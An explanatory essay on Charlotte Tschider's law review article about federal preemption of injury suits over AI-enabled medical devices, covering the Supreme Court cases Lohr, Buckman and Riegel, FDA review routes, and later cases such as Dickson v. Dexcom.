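# Charlotte Tschider's "Medical Device Artificial Intelligence: The New Tort Frontier" and liability for AI medical devices

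## When can a patient injured by a medical device sue its maker?

Charlotte Tschider's *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a BYU Law Review article, is about lawsuits over medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI). Under a doctrine called preemption, US federal law overrides state law and bars most injury suits over the highest-risk devices, on the theory that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already examined them closely. Tschider, who teaches law at Loyola University Chicago, asks whether preemption should still apply when a device contains AI that is both opaque and able to change through learning, a combination she calls dynamic inscrutability. She proposes a three-part test for courts to decide. She considers only injuries caused by a device's design, not suits over labels, and leaves open whether a patient who got past preemption would win.

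### The claims a patient can bring

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and much of it is common law, meaning law that judges made case by case. A patient suing a manufacturer usually claims negligence, strict liability, or both. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the maker owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused the injury. To prove strict liability, the patient must show that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold, and that the defect caused the harm, regardless of how careful the maker was.

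*Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, by Akshay Sreekumar and Peter Horton, lists three kinds of defect: manufacturing defect, design defect and failure to warn. A pacemaker lead, the wire that carries signals between the device and the heart, could have any of them. If a bad weld at the factory makes one lead differ from its design, the patient who receives it has a manufacturing defect claim. If every lead is built as designed, but the wire is too thin to survive years of flexing, the claim is for a design defect. If the maker knew that its leads tended to fracture and didn't warn anyone, the claim is for failure to warn. Tschider concentrates on design partly because federal appeals courts have tended to dismiss warning and labeling claims.

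### What the FDA reviews

Before 1976, new drugs needed federal approval but new devices did not, and the states supervised devices largely as they saw fit. Some had begun to act on their own, including California, which passed a law in 1970 requiring approval before sale. The Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used between 1970 and 1974, did much to bring about federal regulation. By mid-1975 it had been linked to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages, and by early 1976 more than 500 lawsuits were pending, according to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA power over devices and cut back the states' own regulation.

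The Act sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and examination gloves, need only meet general controls like labeling rules. For Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs and surgical drapes, the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, support life, matter greatly to health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk.

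How a device reaches the market matters more for a lawsuit than its class does. Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route and the normal one for a new Class III device. The maker submits its studies, a full description of the components and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. It weighs likely benefits against likely injuries, so it can approve a dangerous device if the benefit is large enough. After approval, the maker may not change the design, manufacturing process or label in any way that affects safety or effectiveness without going back to the FDA.

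The 510(k) route, named after a section of the original Act, is much less demanding. Congress had let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market until the FDA reviewed them. To keep their makers from having a monopoly in the meantime, it also let in new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to old ones. The average PMA review took 1,200 hours and the average 510(k) review took 20, according to figures given to Congress in 1987 and repeated by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Although it began as an exception, 510(k) became the usual route to market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to 32.

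By statute, a new device goes into Class III automatically unless the FDA finds it equivalent to an existing device or moves it to a lower class (FDA, *Cardiovascular Devices; Reclassification of Certain Percutaneous Transluminal Coronary Angioplasty (PTCA) Catheters*, 2010). A novel device of low or moderate risk can move down through De Novo classification. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorized, most of them through 510(k). The strict rule that Tschider wants to loosen applies to devices with premarket approval, so it covers a minority of the AI devices now on sale, though that minority should include the ones most able to hurt someone.

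### The preemption clause and three Supreme Court cases

Under the Act's preemption clause, 21 U.S.C. § 360k(a), no state may "establish or continue in effect" a requirement for a device that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device and that relates to safety, effectiveness, or another matter the federal requirement covers. A state statute mandating thicker wires is plainly a requirement. It is much less clear whether a jury's verdict that the wires were negligently thin also counts as one, and the clause does not resolve this. Congress also did not create a federal right to compensation to replace any state suits the clause barred.

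*Lohr* was the first of three Supreme Court decisions on the question. Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker, and in 1987 she received one with a Medtronic Model 4011 lead. In December 1990 the pacemaker failed, causing a complete heart block that required emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida for negligence and strict liability. The FDA had cleared the lead through 510(k) in 1982, less than two months after Medtronic notified the agency. In a letter, the FDA warned the company not to present the clearance as official approval.

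The Court let all her claims go ahead, voting 9–0 on design and 5–4 on manufacturing and warnings, by the Federalist Society's count. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that 510(k) review was "focused on equivalence, not safety." Because the FDA had compared the lead with older leads and had never required it to take any particular form, he saw no federal design requirement for a Florida jury to contradict. The federal manufacturing and labeling rules applied to nearly all devices alike and were too general to displace state law.

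Two other parts of *Lohr* turned out to matter as much as the result. The first is the parallel claim, a state claim for breach of a duty that matches a federal one. Stevens wrote that nothing in § 360k stops a state from awarding damages for such a breach. The patient may also have to prove carelessness, but that makes the state duty narrower than the federal one and doesn't add to it. The second part came from Justice Stephen Breyer, who voted for Lohr but thought that tort verdicts could be "requirements". He gave the example of a federal rule that calls for a 2-inch wire in a hearing aid. That rule would override a state regulation calling for a 1-inch wire, and a jury award against a company for failing to use a 1-inch wire has the same effect as the regulation. Four other justices agreed with him on that point, giving it a majority.

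The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), concerned bone screws. In 1984 a manufacturer called AcroMed asked the FDA to clear its screws for spinal surgery through 510(k), and the FDA refused. A consulting firm, the Buckman Company, helped AcroMed apply again the next year, and the FDA refused again. The two companies then split the device into plates and screws, renamed the parts, and asked for clearance for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. This time the FDA agreed. Surgeons used the screws in spines, as the law allows them to do, and some 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many of the patients argued that Buckman and AcroMed had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that without the lie the screws would never have reached them. (Tschider writes of "a consultant for Buckman"; Buckman was itself the consultant.)

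The Court rejected these claims because of implied preemption, without relying on § 360k. Implied preemption applies when a state claim would interfere with a federal scheme, even if no clause expressly forbids the claim. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that policing fraud on a federal agency has never been the states' role, and that the FDA has its own means of punishing it, from civil penalties to criminal prosecution. He reasoned that if juries in fifty states could second-guess what a company told the FDA, some companies would not apply and others would send the agency far more paperwork than it needs. A separate section of the Act, § 337(a), also reserves enforcement to the United States. Rehnquist distinguished *Lohr* because Lohr's claims rested on Medtronic's ordinary duty of reasonable care, while the fraud claims existed only because of FDA disclosure rules. This device had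 gone through the lighter 510(k) route, but that does not protect a suit from preemption when the suit is about the maker's dealings with the agency.

*Riegel* settled how preemption applies to devices with premarket approval. In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor inserted a Medtronic balloon catheter, approved two years earlier, into a badly calcified coronary artery. The label advised against use in such arteries and warned against inflating the balloon beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and the catheter burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel was put on life support and had emergency bypass surgery. Medtronic might well have persuaded a jury that the doctor was to blame, but preemption disposed of the main claims before they reached one.

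Justice Antonin Scalia applied the clause in two steps. He first found that the federal government had set requirements for this particular catheter, because premarket approval, unlike 510(k), "is federal safety review", and the maker must then build the device almost exactly as approved. He then found that New York's tort duties were different or additional requirements, adopting Breyer's view from *Lohr* that common-law duties count. He also argued that the FDA weighs the patients a device will harm against those it will save, while a jury sees only the person it harmed. The ruling did not bar parallel claims, and Scalia repeated that states may award damages for violations of FDA regulations, but the Riegels had raised that argument too late for the Court to consider it.

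Ginsburg, the only dissenter, argued that Congress passed the Act because devices were hurting people. Congress knew about the Dalkon Shield suits, yet nobody in the legislative record suggested ending such suits. She thought the clause was meant for schemes like California's, and that a broader reading left patients injured by an approved but unsafe device with no remedy unless the maker had also broken a federal rule. She quoted a former chief counsel of the FDA, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a device's problems and that tort suits were a separate layer of protection. Scalia answered that the text of the clause removes such suits, and that courts should not look for a committee report to confirm it.

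Ginsburg seems to have been right about the history. Stevens, who voted with the majority, agreed with her account of what Congress was trying to do and said that Scalia's policy argument was the Court's own and not Congress's. But he thought that the text went further than Congress had foreseen. Eight justices accepted the result, and Tschider does not ask courts to reopen it, so her argument has to be consistent with *Riegel*.

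### What is left for the patient

The decisions on express and implied preemption leave injured patients few claims they can bring. In *In re Medtronic* (2010), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, adopted the phrase "narrow gap" for what remains. The patient must be suing over conduct that violates the federal Act, or § 360k(a) bars the claim. But the patient must not be suing *because* the conduct violates the Act, since only the government may do that. A traditional state claim, such as negligent manufacture, can meet both conditions if the negligent act also broke a federal requirement. In an example from the lawyers in that case, the FDA's approval calls for welds at 400 degrees, but the maker welds at 300. A patient hurt by a weak weld could sue for negligent manufacture. By contrast, the court treated a claim that the maker was late in reporting failures to the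 FDA as private enforcement of a duty owed to the agency.

The device in that case was a heart lead, like Lora Lohr's. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead connected an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some of the leads fractured and gave patients needless shocks, and Medtronic withdrew the product in October 2007. MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009) reported at least five deaths and about 1,200 consolidated cases. Lohr's lead had come through 510(k), and her design claim survived. Sprint Fidelis had come through the PMA process, as a supplement to the FDA's 1993 approval of an earlier lead system, and the Eighth Circuit rejected the design claims as attacks on the FDA's own weighing of risk and benefit. Medtronic made both leads, and the main difference between the two groups of patients was the FDA process their leads had gone through, which they had no reason to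 know about.

Patients also struggle to plead that a maker departed from its approval, because the company and the FDA usually hold the details of what the approval required. The Eighth Circuit conceded that this objection would have "considerable force" in another case, but these plaintiffs had said they did not need discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. One of the three judges would have let the manufacturing claim continue.

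The contrast between the two routes is a little less clear than the two leading cases make it look. In a footnote, Tschider treats it as firmly established that suits may go forward after a 510(k) review. The FDA took a more qualified view in 2010, when it moved standard balloon catheters, the general type that injured Riegel, down to Class II and the 510(k) route. It stated that the special controls for those catheters were "requirements" under § 360k, even though makers had some freedom in how to meet them. Sreekumar and Horton also point to courts that have found Class II controls specific enough to preempt claims. Since most AI devices are in Class II, their makers have at least an argument for preemption that Medtronic lacked in *Lohr*.

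For devices that have gone through premarket approval or something similarly strict, Tschider reduces the law to four questions about a claim:

1. Does the patient rely on state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, including general tort duties that a jury would define?
2. If the patient alleges a state duty parallel to an FDA requirement, is that requirement specific enough?
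3. Is the state-law requirement mandatory?
4. If the claim passes on all these points, is it still within the area that states have traditionally regulated?

A patient needs to be able to answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to each of the others. The first question comes from *Riegel*, the last from *Buckman*, and the one about specificity from the FDA regulation that the majority relied on in *Lohr*. The question about mandatory duties is harder to find in the three opinions. It may be closest to a rule that the Eighth Circuit applied to the Sprint Fidelis warnings, under which a claim fails if it would require a maker to do something that federal law only permits, because the state would be adding a requirement.

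## Why does Tschider say FDA review is not enough for AI devices?

*Riegel* rests on the premise that premarket approval is a real safety review. Tschider thinks this premise is often false for AI devices, partly because of how the software behaves and partly because of how the FDA reviews it.

### Software that is opaque and keeps changing

Dynamic inscrutability combines two properties, the first of which is opacity. A machine-learning program derives its rules from data. In a neural network, those rules are spread across layers of small calculating units that weigh signals from other units. Engineers can look up every weight and still be unable to explain why the program flagged one scan and not another. Tschider distinguishes this from trade secrecy because the company has no explanation to reveal.

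The second property is self-learning. If a program keeps learning from new data after its release, it may start treating patients by rules the FDA never tested. Tschider writes, "The world is a clinical trial for health AI." The FDA could test an opaque program from the outside and rely on the results as long as the program stayed the same. If the program changes, the old results no longer apply, and its opacity makes the effect of the change hard to see. Tampering is also harder to spot. Tschider imagines someone altering the data behind a brain stimulator so that it delivers too much current, with nobody noticing until the patient is hurt.

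Tschider traces the problem largely to "unsupervised" learning, in which a program looks for patterns without labeled examples. But a network trained on labeled scans can be just as opaque, and with either kind of training the maker can lock the algorithm at release or leave it adaptive, so that it keeps changing. Full dynamic inscrutability is therefore a problem only for adaptive devices, and its size depends on how many of them there are. Tschider accepts that locked algorithms probably carry less risk, though she thinks locking makes them much less useful.

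Tschider's argument about timing is better supported. Like her, the Congressional Research Service describes FDA regulation as judging a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same. Tschider points out that if every significant change needs FDA review again, software that learns continuously would require endless paperwork. Congress has since allowed manufacturers to get some planned changes authorized in advance.

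### Gaps in the review

A device can also reach patients without anyone having examined it as a whole. Tschider describes a surgical robot that goes through premarket approval while the AI directing its movements goes through 510(k) as a separate product. Each might be acceptable by itself, yet the software could still send the robot an instruction that injures someone. If the FDA approved an artificial pancreas without examining its AI, an outsider couldn't tell whether the agency judged the AI low-risk, thought other parts mattered more, or lacked the expertise. Of 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024, 664 were purely software, according to RAPS (2025), a trade news service. Tschider's concern applies most directly to the rest, about a quarter, which were physical devices with AI software.

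Tschider also doubts that the FDA's reviewers know enough about software. The agency's medical device advisers sit on eighteen panels, mostly organized by medical field. When she looked, the panel for circulatory devices had four cardiologists and one expert in regulatory affairs. This is weak evidence about the agency as a whole, because FDA staff also evaluate each application, and the panels are outside advisers who see first-of-a-kind devices, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026) explains. Tschider says that nobody outside the FDA knows how much expert direction the staff or the panels give.

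The rules also leave much undefined. For software that simulates blood flow in the coronary arteries, the special controls require "adequate consideration of privacy and security issues" without defining "adequate". FDA guidance fills in such details but is not binding. Tschider writes that, in practice, a maker that follows the guidance normally satisfies the reviewer, while one that doesn't has to show that it meets the rule some other way. When she wrote, the FDA's only guidance on AI was a 2019 discussion paper. The agency has since issued final guidance on planned changes, draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, and a discussion paper on generative AI, none of which is binding. The exception is cybersecurity, where Congress in 2022 made security plans a legal requirement for devices that can connect to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service.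 Tschider had cited a 2018 inspector general's report that urged the FDA to make cybersecurity a fuller part of premarket review.

Tschider's last objection is to certifying companies instead of examining devices. The FDA began testing this approach in 2017 with its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. Under the plan, the agency might certify a software developer instead of clearing or approving each of its products before sale, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Q&A on Precertification Pilot Program for Software Developers*. Tschider argued that certification suits factories, which aim to make the same thing every time. An AI program has to fit one task and one group of patients, so a careful company can still produce a bad one. She also feared that makers would get a lighter review and keep their protection from lawsuits.

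That didn't happen. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, and its final report concluded that a new framework like this would need legislation, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*. RAPS judged that the program as first envisioned had not been feasible. Tschider's objection to process certification still seems right, but patients no longer have a reason to worry about preemption from Pre-Cert.

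### QuantX and CorPath

Tschider's main example of a self-learning device is QuantX, which helps radiologists judge whether a breast abnormality is cancer. She groups it with unsupervised systems and says it has changed since its release by learning from new data. But she also supposes its maker trained it on images with positive and negative diagnoses, which would be supervised learning.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *QuantX* reproduces, supports the second description. The maker used 652 lesions with outcomes known from biopsies or at least a year of follow-up. The software measures features of a lesion, such as how round it is and how quickly it takes up contrast dye, and combines the measurements into a score. The documentation defines each feature mathematically. A radiologist can see the individual measurements and compare the lesion with similar past cases, so QuantX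 is much less opaque than a deep neural network.

QuantX was probably locked as well. Gottlieb wrote in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.* (2019) that the AI devices authorized up to then generally did not learn in use. Their makers retrained them at intervals and checked each new version before releasing it. He did not name QuantX, but the FDA had authorized it in July 2017, and the decision summary gives a specific version number for the software under review.

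The summary also suggests that the FDA reviews software in some detail. Reviewers went through the hazard analysis, test results, revision history and cybersecurity plans. They also criticized the performance studies, which measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the program scores a random cancer above a random harmless lesion; 0.5 is no better than guessing. QuantX reached 0.86 on the database used to train it and between 0.71 and 0.75 on 111 separate cases. The FDA warned that the first result was not independent and that the second came from a deliberately difficult set. With the software's help, the average AUC of 19 radiologists rose from about 0.71 to 0.76.

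Part of that drop may be due to the harder cases, but software often does worse on patients unlike those it learned from, even if it doesn't change after release. Tschider cites the law professor Nicholson Price on algorithms that learn from patients at university hospitals and are then used in clinics with fewer resources and different patients. This seems a better argument than self-learning for the AI devices that were on sale when she wrote, because it applies to locked ones too.

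Her other main example is CorPath, a robot that helps place stents in coronary arteries. In December 2018 its maker, Corindus, announced that a doctor in another location had used the system on human patients for the first time. Tschider argues that a doctor trained on CorPath could explain the risks of the procedure but probably not those of the AI, especially if another company had designed it. Her worry about informed choice is reasonable, but CorPath may be a poor example of preemption. The company announcement she cites for its AI refers to "FDA clearance", which normally means 510(k), and QuantX came through De Novo. Neither device appears to have had the premarket approval that triggered preemption in *Riegel*.

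### Why she wants lawsuits as well as regulation

Tschider credits the 1976 Act with greatly reducing the potential for widespread injury, and she doesn't want courts to replace the FDA. She treats preemption as a bargain in which a maker pays for a demanding review and is shielded from damages in court, which is fair only if the agency can reasonably prevent injuries. Where it can't, she wants regulation and lawsuits to complement each other, with regulation acting before an injury and lawsuits after it.

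Lawsuits compensate injured patients and can also bring out information. Each side can call experts and demand documents, and a run of similar cases may alert the FDA to a hazard it missed. Tschider thinks this matters more for AI because start-ups often build the software and then sell it, or the whole company, to a larger manufacturer. The people who understand the program best may then work at neither the FDA nor the company seeking approval. Agencies also change their positions. The government told the Supreme Court in *Lohr* that federal law generally did not preempt state injury claims, but in *Riegel* it argued that federal law did preempt claims that an approved device was unsafe. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, likewise describes a feedback loop between liability and regulation, and recommends this model for AI in general.

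To decide how much to leave to each system, Tschider lists six factors:

1. Preventative expense: what quality control and other precautions cost before sale.
2. Regulator efficiency: what government oversight costs, and how well the agency can do it.
3. Consumer self-protection: whether buyers know enough to choose a safe product.
4. Injury risk: the potential for consumers to be hurt.
5. Innovation interest: whether large lawsuits would slow new technology.
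6. Market interest: the direct cost of large class actions to businesses and later investment.

On expense, Tschider argues that more testing before sale would help but could not catch hazards that appear only after an algorithm has changed, and that opacity makes later monitoring harder. On efficiency, she says that FDA review follows a linear product cycle, while AI methods multiply so quickly that even specialists can't keep up. She adds that full oversight would be expensive and would delay useful devices.

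Tschider argues that patients can't do much to protect themselves, because no label can describe a risk that neither the maker nor the FDA understands. Their doctors, whom the law usually treats as the proper audience for warnings, may know little more. She also sees a risk of injury from devices that depend on remote computers and changing data, and from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. The FDA often puts software in a lower risk class if a professional checks its output, as with QuantX, but Tschider argues that people who rely on a tool gradually stop checking it.

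In Tschider's analysis, all four factors favor allowing more lawsuits. A manufacturer would cite the two about innovation and markets against her, and she does not analyze them in detail. In a footnote she calls the potential cost of AI device suits "completely unknown and truly anyone's guess", adds that device suits in general are very expensive, and says the other factors might outweigh the cost. That is possible, but she has no estimate of the cost, which weakens her claim about the best overall balance more than her case for compensation. Lawsuits may also fail to produce information about opaque software, because an expert witness may be no more able to explain the algorithm than an FDA reviewer was. She acknowledges that this would make it hard to prove what caused an injury.

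### How many devices does this affect?

Tschider concedes that preemption does not bar claims over about 95% of medical devices on the market. The share is slightly higher for AI devices, based on two breakdowns of the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices by review route, one in FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* in 2025 and one by IntuitionLabs on September 5, 2026.

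| Count of the FDA's list | Total | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Law Blog, July 2025 | 1,247 | 1,195 (96%) | 36 (3%) | 16 (1%) |
| IntuitionLabs, September 2026 | 1,614 | 1,553 (96.2%) | 40 (2.5%) | 21 (1.3%) |

The list grew by 367 entries between the two counts, and only five of those came through premarket approval. The list is probably incomplete, because the FDA finds devices by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and could miss an approved device whose summary doesn't mention its AI. Even so, the strict rule from *Riegel* directly covers very few AI products.

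Tschider gives the usual reply that the few affected devices include the most dangerous ones. A single device can also injure many patients. All the Sprint Fidelis suits, for example, concerned one approved lead. The number of affected devices would also grow if courts extended preemption to AI that went through 510(k) separately and then became part of an approved machine.

This reply is right about what is at stake, but there is less evidence that the FDA reviews these particular devices poorly. IntuitionLabs cites a study of the 903 devices authorized by August 2024, in which roughly half had no reported clinical performance study. But 877 of them came through 510(k), and patients can usually already sue over injuries from those devices. Premarket approval requires much more clinical evidence, and Tschider does not describe a case in which AI in an approved device injured someone after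 the FDA had failed to examine it.

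## How would her three-part test work, and would courts accept it?

Tschider's test consists of what she calls the structural, design and technology inquiries. Courts could probably adopt much of the structural inquiry under existing law. The other two would be harder to accept, because judges would have to examine how thoroughly the FDA did its job, which *Riegel* and *Buckman* both discourage. In every case, she wants the court to look at what the agency did with the particular device, so a judge could not excuse a missing review on the ground that the FDA has to manage risk across a whole industry.

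### The test applied to a bionic pancreas

Tschider's example is a bionic pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, software calculates how much insulin is needed, and a pump delivers it. Suppose the software sets the dose too high and the patient is hurt.

Under the structural inquiry, the court checks whether the whole system had premarket approval. It then checks whether the FDA reviewed the software, either as part of that approval or in a separate one. If the FDA classified the software separately and never reviewed it with the system, the suit can go ahead. The maker has to prove that the review took place, even if this means disclosing confidential parts of its application.

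If the maker succeeds, the court moves to the design inquiry. It looks in special controls or FDA guidance for a federal requirement that applies to the AI, reading these documents broadly in the patient's favor. Then it looks for evidence that the FDA checked the design against that requirement, such as a checklist, successive versions of the application or letters to the company. Preemption stands if the FDA did check; otherwise the maker loses that defense, though the patient still has to prove the rest of the case.

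In the technology inquiry, a court would check whether the software that hurt the patient differs materially from what the FDA reviewed, and whether the maker filed any supplement the change required. Locked software that went through a full review would normally pass. If the software is adaptive, the court would presume it has changed, and the maker would have to show otherwise. A maker would have to pass all three inquiries to keep its protection.

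### How the iLet reached the market

Tschider had in mind the iLet, which its maker, Beta Bionics, was still testing when she wrote. The FDA (2023) later cleared the iLet's dosing software through 510(k), as a Class II device substantially equivalent to Control-IQ, an existing insulin controller. The FDA also cleared the pump, a separate device, through 510(k), according to its announcement. The software and pump form a bionic pancreas when combined with a compatible glucose monitor.

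The iLet, Tschider's main example, never had premarket approval, so it is one of the many AI devices that the strict rule in *Riegel* doesn't cover. A patient hurt by it would pass the structural inquiry at once but would hardly need Tschider's test, since *Lohr* already lets most suits over 510(k) devices proceed.

The iLet also shows that a device's route to market is an imperfect guide to how closely the FDA examined it. Beta Bionics submitted a randomized trial of 440 people at 16 sites, a hazard analysis, and the results of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the software. The device also adapts to each patient. It starts with only the patient's weight, calculates a dose every five minutes, and keeps adjusting to that person's needs, which the FDA calls "lifelong adaptive learning" in its summary. So the agency can evaluate an adaptive device, at least one that adapts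 in a fairly confined way.

### Which part of the device failed?

Tschider bases the structural inquiry partly on *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. Walter Shuker received an artificial hip in 2009. The FDA had cleared most of its parts through 510(k), but had given its metal liner premarket approval for use in a different hip system. Less than two years later, Shuker was in pain, and his surgeon found metal debris in his body. He needed several more operations.

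Shuker and his wife argued that the court should treat the whole hip implant as the device, and that federal law should not protect it because the FDA had never approved that combination of parts. The court considered only the liner. It reasoned that the statute defines a device to include "any component, part, or accessory", that doctors may lawfully use parts in ways the FDA has not approved, and that the FDA favored this reading. Because the liner had premarket approval, preemption barred the negligence and strict liability claims about its safety. The court allowed a separate claim that the company had negligently promoted the liner for an unapproved use.

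This approach should help a patient in the opposite situation, the one that concerns Tschider. If 510(k) software fails inside an approved bionic pancreas, a court that examines each part separately would find that the software had no premarket approval. But defense lawyers also welcomed the decision. Yeary (2018) wrote on the Drug & Device Law blog that the Third Circuit "got the most important issue right".

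Because an application for premarket approval covers every component, a maker can argue that approval of the system extended to its software, even if the software had its own 510(k) clearance. Tschider would require the maker to prove that the FDA had comprehensively reviewed the software. The Third Circuit found that the liner's approval had imposed requirements on features such as its composition and dimensions, and did not consider how carefully the FDA had reviewed the liner.

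Injuries that involve several parts are harder still. Shuker's lawyers said the debris came from friction between the liner and the rest of the artificial hip, but the court treated the claim as a challenge to the liner because the alleged defect depended on it. If an approved surgical robot and its 510(k) software caused an injury together, the robot's maker could likewise argue that the claim challenges the robot.

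The result may also vary by region. The Third Circuit started from a presumption against preemption in health and safety matters. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, reads express preemption clauses with no presumption either way, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess*.

### Preemption after a lighter review

Tschider also worried that courts would extend preemption to reviews less demanding than premarket approval, including De Novo. One sentence in her article seems to recommend this, but it must be missing a "not". She tells courts to uphold *Lohr*'s outcome, "that anything short of a full review should be preempted", but *Lohr* reached the opposite result, and in her next sentence she warns against preemption for shortened reviews.

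The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana made the extension she feared in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.* Katelyn Dickson, who had type 1 diabetes, wore a Dexcom G6, a skin patch that measures glucose continuously and alerts the user when it is dangerously low. In October 2022 her glucose dropped and she crashed her car at 65 miles per hour. She alleged that the G6 had given no alert. Dickson was pregnant, and the user guide warned against using the device during pregnancy, but her doctor had advised her to use it. Dexcom had paid that doctor more than $145,000 between 2019 and 2022.

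The FDA had authorized the G6 through De Novo in 2018, subject to special controls that included clinical studies of its accuracy and a strategy for transmitting readings reliably. In July 2024, Judge James Cain held that these controls were federal requirements specific to the device, because its classification depended on them. Dickson did not allege that Dexcom had violated any of them, and Cain dismissed her design claim because he concluded that it would add to the federal requirements. In 2021, a federal court in Georgia could not decide whether similar claims over the G6 were preempted, because the FDA had not yet codified the controls.

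Judge Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana let Dickson rewrite her claim about warnings, but in September 2024 he permanently dismissed it too. She had relied on published analyses of injury reports, which he said did not show a new or greater risk. He also refused her request for more discovery.

Andrew Tauber, a contributor to the Drug & Device Law blog, describes *Dickson* as the first ruling to preempt claims over a De Novo device, and defends it. He argues that De Novo is a safety review, unlike the equivalence check in *Lohr*, because applicants must submit scientific evidence that the special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Tauber thinks *Lohr* was outdated on the day it was decided, and in a later post he says that the FDA, rather than lay juries, should determine how devices are designed. He admits that the overwhelming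 majority of lower courts have read *Lohr* as ruling out preemption for devices like the one in *Dickson*.

The point about safety evidence is a good one, but if special controls are enough for preemption, the result is hard to confine to De Novo devices. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, points out that special controls cover a whole category, including later devices that come through 510(k), while *Riegel* relied on premarket approval being specific to one device. The iLet's software is in this position, because the FDA found that it complied with the special controls for its type. Beta Bionics (2023) launched the iLet paired with the Dexcom G6, so a court that followed *Dickson* might dismiss design claims against both Beta Bionics and Dexcom.

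Judge Cain also moved quickly from the existence of special controls to dismissing the whole design claim. Unlike a premarket approval, a rule requiring accuracy studies leaves the company many choices about how an alert works. A jury could find one of those choices careless without contradicting any FDA requirement.

Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, predict, though not with certainty, that the Supreme Court would reject preemption for De Novo devices because it increasingly decides cases on the text of the statute. They also think the Court should reject it, because lawsuits make companies bear the cost of the risks they create and provide a backstop if the regulator misses something.

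So far *Dickson* has had limited support. In his second ruling, Judge Cain cites *Higginbottom v. Dexcom*, an August 2024 decision from California, as agreeing with him. Johnson reports that lower courts have generally not addressed De Novo preemption directly, with *Dickson* as the exception. He also cites a 2025 *Science* article by Sara Gerke and David Simon on new case law and the liability risks for makers of medical AI. As a district court ruling, *Dickson* does not bind other district courts, but other companies can now use its reasoning.

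### Did the FDA review the design?

FDA guidance is a weak foundation for the design inquiry because it is not binding. A jury that punished a company for departing from guidance would seem to break the rule that defeated the Sprint Fidelis warning claims, which Tauber quotes from *McMullen v. Medtronic* (2005), an earlier Seventh Circuit decision. In *Thompson v. DePuy Orthopaedics* (2015), which Judge Cain discusses, an Ohio federal court refused to give preemptive effect to FDA suggestions that did not mandate any particular warning. A court that won't treat guidance as a requirement when a company relies on it is unlikely to do so when a patient relies on it.

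Reading "requirement" broadly could even hurt patients, because the same word in the preemption clause determines which state claims are barred. If a vague special control counts as a requirement when a patient sues over a violation, a manufacturer can also invoke it to seek dismissal. Tauber cites *Kelsey v. Alcon Laboratories* (2019), in which a Utah court used special controls to preempt design and manufacturing claims over a device cleared through 510(k). Tschider wants a broad reading to expand parallel claims, but it might reduce the much larger group of suits that *Lohr* allows.

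Tschider acknowledges that courts disagree about how specific a federal requirement must be to support a parallel claim. Citing a 2011 article by Elliot Tarloff, she describes the Fifth and Seventh Circuits as more liberal toward these claims and the Eighth as insisting that the requirement refer specifically to the device. A patient who relied on a rule about "adequate consideration of privacy and security issues" might reach discovery in Texas or Illinois, but probably not in Minnesota.

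A more basic problem is that this inquiry doesn't match the parallel claim on which Tschider builds it. A parallel claim depends on whether the maker broke a federal requirement, but her inquiry depends on whether the FDA reviewed the design against that requirement. The iLet limits automatic correction doses to 3 units of insulin when it is working from the glucose monitor. Suppose a similar device had premarket approval, the FDA had checked that limit, and the maker then sold software that could give 6 units. The maker would have broken a requirement, so current law should allow a parallel claim. Under Tschider's design inquiry, preemption would still apply because the FDA had reviewed the limit. To avoid preemption, the patient would have to rely on the technology inquiry and show that the software was no longer the approved version.

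If the maker met every requirement but the FDA never checked the device's security design, the patient would have no parallel claim, because such a claim depends on a violation. Tschider would still let the patient sue. That may be fair, since nobody at the agency considered the risk, but courts would need to create a new exception to *Riegel* rather than apply the existing one for parallel claims.

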